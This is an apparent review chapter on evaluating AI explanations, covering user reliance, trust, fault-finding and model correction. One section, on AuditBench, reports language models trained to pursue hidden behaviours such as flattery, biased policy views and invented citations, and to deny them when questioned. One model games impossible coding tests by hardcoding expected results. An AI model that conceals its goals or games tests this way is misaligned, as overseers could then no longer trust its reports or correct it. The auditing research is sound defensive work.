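The task gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is 95% accurate and the user is still 70% accurate, a user who rejects all the AI's errors must also accept almost 88% of its right answers just to match its accuracy. Even perfect judgment about when to reject would add only 3.5 percentage points, because the AI makes only 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the user corrects 70% of them.

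The algebra in the appendix is correct and gives the same numbers. The notation averages a and b over the whole dataset, as if every case had both a right and a wrong suggestion, but the results hold if we read a and b as shares of the right and the wrong suggestions.

### Whether users are equally accurate on every case they reject

The proofs rely on the user having the same accuracy, h, on every rejected case, whether the AI was right or wrong. That is a strong assumption, because people don't choose at random which suggestions to reject.

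In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), students answered visual puzzles and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, they switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. If that confidence is justified, users are more accurate than usual on the cases where they keep their own answers.

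Suppose our user accepts 90% of the AI's right suggestions and 90% of its wrong ones. She rejects a suggestion only when she is sure of the answer, so she is right on 95 of the 100 cases she decides alone. The team gets 720 + 95 = 815 cases right out of 1,000 and beats the AI's 800, even though the theorem implies that a team with these acceptance rates can't beat the AI. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out complementary performance for people who know their own strengths. An overconfident user might do worse than the formula predicts.

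The assumption can also make the team look better than it is, because a scan that the network misreads may well be hard for the doctor too. In the example with a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, most of the gain came from the user answering correctly in 70 of the 100 cases where they rejected a wrong AI answer. If the user were still 70% accurate overall but right on only 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the team would score 82.2% instead of 85.8%. At 10%, it would score 80.4%, barely better than the AI alone.

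*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves a related limit for rules that combine two partners' answers based on each partner's confidence. Above a certain correlation between the partners, no such rule can beat the better partner, because both are mostly guessing when they disagree. A rule that ignores confidence and picks at random when they disagree gets the average of the two accuracies, which would be 0.75 here. These limits apply to combining confidence figures, and a good explanation might give the user information that neither partner's confidence reflects.

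When a task has only two answers, such as "high-grade" and "lower-grade", a doctor who switches to the other answer always corrects a wrong suggestion and always turns a right one into an error. The formula therefore applies only if "rejecting" a suggestion means setting it aside and judging afresh, which may lead the doctor to the same grade. If rejecting means choosing the other grade, the team with a = b = 0.9 scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 instead of 0.79. The team still can't beat the AI, so the impossibility result holds here.

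When there are more than two answers, a discussion with the AI may also lead the user to one that neither had proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes. The formula has no place for this. An evaluator can avoid all these assumptions by measuring final answers directly:

team accuracy = m × (share right when the AI is right) + (1 − m) × (share right when the AI is wrong)

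The appendix also includes a proof that people who see only the AI's answer, with no explanation or other information about it, can never achieve complementary performance. The argument is that they cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. But they can see the case, so a doctor looking at a scan may notice that the suggested grade is absurd. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and that this was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. An explanation therefore has to improve people's existing ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can also weaken that ability.

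### Experiments in which explanations raised acceptance

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. To give explanations a fair chance, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so the two could correct each other.

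The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for an answer for the LSAT. Some explanations came from the AI and others from experts.

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly increase this gain compared with showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out.

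A pilot with 150 people suggests how the losses arise. People accepted more of the AI's errors when the explanation highlighted only the words supporting its answer. The effect was weaker when the explanation also highlighted words supporting the opposite answer. One beer review opened with praise and ended with criticism, so a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading before the criticism.

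Explanations written by language models are easier to read than highlighted words, but they have often had similar effects on decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, written explanations made people follow the AI more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers separated right from wrong predictions only after finding no gain in accuracy, so this pattern needs a test planned in advance.

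Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They had 27 students answer up to 16 visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence out of 5 |
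|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. The sample was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy from the explanation, but the growth in confidence matches what Hong and Roth found among people predicting GPT-4's answers. The students also relied on the AI too little. Their accuracy never reached 50%, although the researchers had told them that the AI was about 76% accurate.

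In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while creation tasks tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate, as expected from the formula. AI explanations made no significant difference to these results. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about explanations from current language models.

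### Explanations that let people check the answer

In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only when they help a person verify the AI's answer, which most explanations don't do. Highlighting "dull" in a film review shows which word influenced the classifier, but a person still has to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the film. A route drawn through a maze does allow this check, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall.

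*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI. The paper treats overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation saves little effort on an easy maze, but on a hard one, following a marked route is much quicker than finding one.

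The results fit this account. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more errors. Offering a bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people gave up some of their payment for the AI's help on a harder task or for clearer explanations.

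Mazes are close to an ideal case because a person can verify a route by following it. No marking on a brain scan can prove that a glioma is high-grade, because high-grade and lower-grade tumours can have similar outlines. A doctor could check some of the claims in a written rationale, such as the patient's age or an earlier test result, but the grade could be wrong even if all those claims are true.

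Cohen and colleagues provide the clearest contrast between tasks where explanations can and can't be checked. They ran two further experiments with separate groups of 20 students, one using visual puzzles and the other LSAT questions. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The researchers counted an AI error as recovered only if the student rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

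| Task and help | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
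| LSAT: answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they read a fluent explanation and from 37.5% when they saw the probability the AI gave to each option. But neither recovery (p = .055) nor overall accuracy differed significantly across the four kinds of AI help, so these results are not enough to conclude that the explanation hid the errors and the probabilities revealed them.

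A true gap this wide would be important, but the study was too small to settle whether it exists. Each group had 80 chances to recover from an error, so the percentages represent 13 and 30 successes. By the usual formula, detecting a gap of this size takes about 64 independent judgments per group, but four judgments from the same student are not independent. The groups also saw different AI systems, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the explanations and a neural network trained on such puzzles supplying the probabilities. Claude's mistakes may simply have been harder to spot.

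Explanations written by ChatGPT-5 helped students answer the LSAT questions. Students who read them were right on 72.5% of the questions, compared with 60% for the AI alone, and no other group did better than the AI. These students also accepted more of the AI's right answers and recovered from more of its errors, two benefits that earlier experiments had rarely found together.

A plausible reason is that the reader can check a logical argument. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can find a bad inference from the text alone. With a shape puzzle, the student has to translate a sentence back into a picture before judging it. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar mismatch between words and images, but they also point out that the two experiments differed in the AI model, the explanations and the probabilities. On the LSAT, the AI often gave very high probabilities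 to wrong answers, so the probabilities were little use as a warning.

The LSAT result needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 science and engineering students, who all answered the same ten questions. No group answered without AI help, so the experiment shows that people with explanations beat the AI, but not that they beat people working alone. The paper also reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for both recovery and accuracy, and one of them is probably a reporting error. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

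Bansal and colleagues found no gain from explanations on LSAT questions in a much larger experiment. They compared explanations with a confidence figure, which was also the weakest form of help in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, so the choice of comparison doesn't explain why the results differ. The explanations were different, though. Cohen and colleagues reused the experts' explanations from the earlier experiment and found that they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Newer models may write arguments that are easier to follow and check, but one small study can't establish that.

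People can also check an answer against its sources. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers, Sun compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and a plain uncertainty figure. All participants could also see the underlying evidence. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence. This is only an association, since sceptical people may prefer evidence anyway, but it suggests that an explanation without access to its sources leaves out what more careful users want.

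### Trust that people report and trust that a system deserves

People's trust ratings don't show whether a system is trustworthy. The students in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzle experiment rated their trust in the AI at 4.54 out of 5 when it showed probabilities, though it was wrong on four of every ten puzzles. On the LSAT, only one kind of help clearly worked, and accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 72.5%, but trust ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of help.

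Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation (UCD Smurfit School, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*).

| Rating on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With explanation |
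|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works), 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

Explanations raised trust and reduced the wish to appeal. Participants' feeling that the court had treated them with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. This is a benefit, because people who lose a case deserve to know why, and a court treats them better when it explains itself. Even with explanations, trust ratings were near the middle of the scale, and participants on average still leaned towards appealing.

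But the published account gives no sign that the researchers varied whether the ruling was correct. An explanation that discourages appeals is helpful when the ruling is sound but harmful when it isn't. If 100 people lose their cases and 10 of the rulings are wrong, a court would want the 10 to appeal and most of the 90 to accept the result. An explanation that makes everyone a little less likely to appeal discourages the 10 as well as the 90, just as a convincing heat map can make a doctor accept both right and wrong grades. The defendant in a bail case has even more to lose, because an appeal may be the only way to find out that the model used race.

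A study could test this by giving half the participants a ruling with a planted error, such as a prior conviction that belongs to someone else, and measuring whether the explanation makes them more likely to appeal. It could also include a group that reads an empty explanation, to separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of simply receiving one. The participants were also only imagining a loss, and someone facing a real sentence might read the same explanation much more critically.

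### How overselling single answers can lower trust in the system

Making every explanation more convincing may raise local trust in each answer but lower global trust in the system. Jin, Li and Hamarneh predict this from theories of how people come to trust one another.

According to these theories, people provisionally trust a stranger based on credentials, reputation and past record, then revise that trust with experience. Early trust depends on the belief that the other person would suffer consequences for cheating. Later trust rests on knowing them well enough to predict their behaviour. The deepest form is the belief that they will protect one's interests without supervision. Predictability helps even when the behaviour is bad. For example, a doctor who knows that a network fails on blurred scans can use it safely on sharp ones.

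An explanation oversells an answer when it makes the user more confident than the answer deserves. Suppose a doctor uses a network that is right 90% of the time, and its explanations look equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. A convincing explanation should then leave her 90% sure of the answer. If it leaves her 99% sure, she will expect one wrong answer in every 100 convincing cases and get ten, with no way of telling in advance which ones they will be.

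If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its explanations look convincing for 80% of those errors, 8% of all cases combine an error with a convincing explanation. A user then has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one such case in 25. If the explanations look convincing for only 20% of the errors, the chance falls to about 40%, and most errors come with a visible reason for doubt. Those errors damage trust less because the user can learn to treat such explanations as a warning.

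After a few bad surprises, the doctor may discount every explanation, including those that accompany right answers. In the earlier example, a user with 70% accuracy and an 80% accurate AI reached 85.8% together because she rejected half of its wrong suggestions and few of its right ones. If she stops using the system, her accuracy falls back to 70%, and the explanations that raised her trust in each answer have done her more harm than the AI's errors did.

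Whether trust falls this way depends on whether users find out about the errors. A neurosurgeon may learn the true grade from a biopsy within days. Someone who accepts a court's explanation and doesn't appeal may never learn that the ruling was wrong, so their undeserved trust could last indefinitely. Jin, Li and Hamarneh consider this objection and reply that trust gained from misleading explanations leaves people open to manipulation.

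None of the experiments above followed users long enough to show global trust rising or falling. A direct test would have doctors use the same system for several weeks and tell them the true diagnosis after each case. It would compare explanations that look convincing for every answer with explanations that look weaker when the answer is wrong. The evaluator would record trust in each answer and trust in the system separately, along with a and b, to see whether doctors who trusted the system more were also better at knowing when to overrule it.

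## Testing whether explanations help people find and correct model errors

A neurosurgeon who overrules a network's wrong grade corrects one decision, but the network will misread similar scans in the same way until someone finds out why and changes the network. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. In their survey, 38.2% of the researchers and practitioners had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

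### The correction cycle

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the images. She has to complete four steps to repair it, and an evaluator can measure each one.

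| Step | In the X-ray example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She suspects that the network is unsound | How often people flag faulty networks, and how often they flag sound ones |
| Locate | She identifies the tag as the cause | How many people name the real cause, and how many wrong causes they pursue |
| Change | She removes the tags from the training images and retrains | Time and number of actions |
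| Check | She tests new X-rays with and without tags | Errors fixed, right answers spoiled, and any remaining effect of the tag |

Success rates multiply from step to step. If 60% of engineers notice the fault, half of those find the cause and 80% of those remove it, only 24% repair the network. If an explanation helps 75% of those who notice the fault find its cause, instead of 50%, the total rises to 36%. An evaluator who records only whether people noticed a problem would miss that gain. The study also needs a group that works without the explanation, because an engineer can find many faults just by reading the network's errors.

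A person's role determines what they can change. A developer can alter the training data, while a doctor may want the system to obey a safety rule but have no authority to retrain it. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, most explanation methods don't specify which users may modify what, or how their feedback reaches the model.

### Finding a false cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested the first two steps on networks they had trained to have faults. One network sorted hand X-rays by bone age, and the researchers had pasted an "MGH" hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The team repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

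They first checked that each network used its cue. They took images that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and measured the share that it then classified as pre-puberty. They called a network faulty if this share exceeded 0.85, and sound if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps with a measure of visual similarity. On their reading, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Three scores cover three situations:

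- **Known cue:** how closely the faulty network's map of a tagged image resembles an ideal map that highlights only the tag.
- **Unknown cue:** how closely the faulty network's map of an untagged image resembles a sound network's map of the same image. If the two look alike, an engineer who has only untagged images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two networks' maps resemble each other when the image does carry a tag. If they look alike, the map can incriminate a sound network.

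These are the results for the tag on the hand X-rays:

| Score | Better if | Plain gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag that the researchers knew about, but its maps looked much the same whether the network was faulty or sound. That fits with the method tracing outlines even in untrained networks, since a printed tag has sharp outlines. Plain gradients had a similar problem on the dog photographs, where the sound network's maps resembled the ideal tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than the faulty network's maps did (0.71). An engineer therefore couldn't tell from a highlighted tag whether the network was faulty. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

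The researchers conclude that the methods can't reliably detect unknown cues. Their figures for plain gradients are less clear-cut. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps of ordinary images did differ. But an engineer has no sound version of her network to compare it with, and none of the three scores measures how much two sound networks differ from each other. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studied the same question with a measure that applies to every type of explanation, and concluded that some types may detect unknown cues after all.

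Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Help | Sound, unwarned | Sound, warned | Faulty, unwarned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
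| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants with concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. These scores measure how much an answer depends on a concept that the user has named in advance, so they can reveal a tag only to someone who already suspects tags. Among unwarned participants, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, which suggests that they had some doubt but did not identify the fault. Those shown influential training images also gave the sound classifier a median rating of 3, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the faulty one.

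The study's practical advice is to use these methods to confirm a suspicion. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag should compute heat maps for images that contain it, and for the class it is thought to signal.

### Audits of language models with planted faults

More recent tests of whether investigators can find an unknown fault use language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this objective. Four human teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped them succeed, and people who have learned the objective cannot repeat the test.

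Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

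The investigator questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
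| A helper model writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools work without reading or altering a model's internals. The five that use the internals helped in one setting, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models that had received the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

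In one case, an internal tool helped an investigator find a fault in a model. The model expressed scepticism about laws regulating AI, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. After a sparse autoencoder pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about particular laws and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 when a helper model wrote the opening words.

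Tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never used it. The honesty tool led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those. In one case, a model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A study that scored only the tool's output would have counted this as a success.

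*AuditBench* has no equivalent of the false-alarm score, because every model in it has a planted fault. An investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would lead it to report a fault in a sound model. The investigator was an AI system, so the results may not hold for people, who might use the tools better or tire of them sooner.

### Why natural faults may be harder to find

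Planting a fault in a model can leave traces that make the fault easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from three activation-reading tools on naturally occurring behaviours.

How the behaviours were planted also affects the result. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose faults were not planted, so a tool's success on one group is weak evidence of its value in practice.

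Natural faults can also take forms that a pasted tag doesn't imitate. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that was meant to decide which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, because the hospital had given patients with asthma better care from the start. A heat map that highlighted asthma would have been faithful and looked sensible to a doctor, since asthma does matter, but the model had the direction of the effect wrong. More records from the same hospital would not have revealed the error, because they would have shown the same pattern.

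Defenders of the tools reply that the tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which an investigator can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to establish whether the tools help generate hypotheses, but they show why a study of that question needs a comparison group that sees only the behaviour.

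Planted faults are still useful because the evaluator knows what the fault is. Tests that use them would give better evidence if evaluators planted cues of different strengths and included sound models. Evaluators could also add natural faults that researchers have already confirmed, such as a hip-fracture network's reliance on the type of scanner. They would give the network and its explanations to people unfamiliar with the case and count how many discovered that it relied on scanner type.

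### Correcting a model through its explanation

Once people have found the cause of an error, they need a way to correct it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that lets users change its model by editing the explanation. EluciDebug sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball" and displayed the words it used as bars, whose heights showed how strongly each word pointed to each topic. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

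Dragging a bar changed the classifier directly. The classifier estimates how probable a word is in a topic from its count in the training messages plus a small starting value, normally 1:

probability of a word in a topic = (starting value + count of the word) / (sum of all starting values + sum of all counts)

Suppose the program tracks ten words that together occur 40 times in the hockey messages, and "ice" accounts for two of those occurrences. Its probability is (1 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 0.06. If a user drags the bar to raise the word's starting value from 1 to 11, the probability becomes (11 + 2) / (20 + 40), or about 0.22. If "ice" has a probability of 0.06 in the baseball messages, it favored neither topic before the change. Afterwards, each occurrence multiplies the odds of "hockey" by about 3.6.

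The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The program began with only ten labelled messages. One group used the full system, while the control group saw no explanations and could only label messages. The study measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

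| Result | With explanations | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1, classifier using a small set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, classifier using every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much as the control group's. But they labelled far fewer messages, and when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word, the control group's classifiers were better. Explanations helped most when data were scarce. If users can label messages quickly, they may do better without explanations, and an evaluation needs a group that only labels messages to detect this.

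EluciDebug worked because its explanation showed the actual quantities in a simple classifier. A neural network has no bar for "snow" that a developer could drag down. Ross and colleagues offer an alternative, in which a person marks the parts of each input that should not matter and the training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

total penalty = errors on the labels + λ × sum of (sensitivity to each marked part)²

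The training loss also includes a standard term that keeps the network's weights small. The number λ sets how much the reasons count relative to the labels. If λ is too high, the network ignores the labels and performs no better than guessing.

Researchers trained an ordinary network on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had shade 180 and every 7 had shade 80. In the test images the shades were random. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, where it read a 7 as a 3 because of the square. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

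Ross and colleagues knew where the false cue was. For cases where nobody does, they propose training a series of networks, each barred from relying on what the earlier ones relied on most. An expert then chooses the network with the best reasons. In their test, the second network already ignored the grey squares, but some later ones began to use them again, so the expert has to examine every network. The study involved no experts, so it did not test whether people would choose well.

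### Correcting concept values

Another approach is to build the network so that people can correct its intermediate steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network whose first part predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space", and whose second part computes the answer from those concepts alone. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that value, and the second part recalculates the arthritis grade.

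A hypothetical network separates two sparrow species. It adds 2 points for a striped chest and 1 for a white throat, subtracts 1.5 for a warm-coloured eyebrow, and classifies the bird as a Savannah sparrow if the total is above zero. For one Savannah sparrow, it detects the throat and the eyebrow but misses the stripes, so the total is −0.5 and the classification is wrong. A user who ticks "striped chest" raises the total to 1.5 and corrects the classification.

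The design lost little accuracy compared with a standard network. On knee X-rays, its best versions made slightly smaller errors, and on photographs of 200 bird species, its best version was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert correcting the model by replacing wrong concept values with the true ones. This made its predictions much more accurate than the standard network's.

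In newer simulations, correcting concepts also improved accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose with each additional group of corrected concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports how often corrections turned right answers into wrong ones. On bird photographs, corrections raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 60.7% of the errors but made 9.9% of the right answers wrong, which is about 143 errors fixed and 76 introduced per 1,000 photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, corrections fixed about 75 errors and introduced about 22 per 1,000. The study also included a control that supplied the same number of concepts per image but scrambled which was which, to check that any gain came from the concepts' meaning.

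Real users make far fewer corrections than simulated users do. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 705 people classify either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight of them.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
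| The AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

On the sparrows, only people who saw the concepts did significantly better than unaided people. On the emails, all three kinds of help worked about equally well. In the full sample, people who saw the concepts did not do significantly better on either task than people who saw only the answer.

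People tended to change the right concepts but left most errors in place. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgment, they changed 22% and 9%. Of the people who could change concepts, 35% never changed any. Even among the rest, the rate for wrongly detected concepts on the sparrows works out at only about half.

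When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never made a change, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = .049). People who make changes may just be more careful. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference on the emails. But care may help more with bird photographs than with emails. A study could settle this by requiring a randomly chosen group to review every concept.

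The number of edits is also a poor measure of correction. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts divided their edits almost evenly between fixing errors and testing what would happen if a feature were different. Lay users of accurate models mostly made the second kind of edit, which may teach them something about the model but doesn't correct its errors.

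Even a perfect correction fixes only one case. The network will miss the stripes on the next sparrow unless a developer collects the corrections and trains the network on them.

### When only the explanation is repaired

People who use explanations to repair a model may make the explanation look right without fixing the model's fault. Jin, Li and Hamarneh object to improving the explanation method without improving the network, but a repair meant to improve the network can accidentally have the same result. Ross and colleagues, for example, penalize a network for being sensitive to very small changes in the marked pixels. A network could keep the penalty low by becoming insensitive to small changes in a grey square while still reacting to large ones.

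Concept corrections have the same weakness. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) used heat maps to examine which parts of an image such networks rely on, and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A value labelled "bone spur" might therefore depend on a hospital tag. Koh and colleagues recommend measuring how accurately a network predicts each concept on new data before trusting any edits, but add that this check can fail if the new data contain the same false cue.

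To find out whether a repair is only cosmetic, an engineer can change the cue and leave everything else alone. In the X-ray example, she adds the tag to new images that don't have one and counts how many of the model's answers switch to the class the tag used to signal.

| Network | Heat map highlights the tag | Accuracy on new images from the same hospital | Answers that switch when she adds the tag |
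|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Yes | 95% | 90% |
| Genuinely repaired | No | 90% | 4% |
| Only the heat map repaired | No | 95% | 85% |

The heat maps of the last two networks look equally good, and the one that still has the fault scores higher on ordinary accuracy. Ross and colleagues' random grey squares work in the same way. Their best evidence that the network had stopped using the squares is that its accuracy recovered on those images. For a concept bottleneck model, the engineer would also check whether adding the tag changes the "bone spur" value.

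She can run this test only if she knows the cue. If she has only a general suspicion, she can test the network on X-rays from other hospitals. A large drop in accuracy is evidence that a fault remains, but it doesn't identify the cause, so she starts the cycle again.

The engineer also has to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else, which Moshkovitz and colleagues warn can happen when people intervene based on an explanation. Overall accuracy can hide this damage. A repair that fixes 60 errors and introduces 50 new ones looks like a small improvement, but the 50 new errors may all be in patients with the same rare condition. She should run the old and new networks on the same fresh cases, count the answers that changed in each direction, and see which patients the new network gets wrong that the old one got right.

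## Designing explanations that users can follow and question

After repairing a network, an engineer still has to decide what doctors will see beside its answers. The usual display shows one answer and one heat map supporting it. The doctor has to guess what the highlighted region means and sees no evidence for any other answer. Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest several changes to this display for future research. They did not test these changes, but experiments on similar designs suggest the possible benefits and drawbacks of each.

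### Adding what a heat map leaves out

One way to improve a heatmap is to add a caption. Heat on a fox's ear doesn't show which feature of the ear the classifier used, but the caption "long ears" would. In the researchers' example, a classifier recognises a bee partly by a flower in the picture. Heat on the petals alone might puzzle a viewer, but adding a caption that describes the flower makes it clear that the classifier is using the wrong feature.

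However, a language model captioning a heatmap that highlights a fox's ear may write "long ears" because people notice long ears, even if the classifier responded to the colour. The caption would make the explanation easier to follow but less faithful. An evaluator can test the caption by changing only the length of the ears in the picture and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to measure the faithfulness of explanations that mix words and images.

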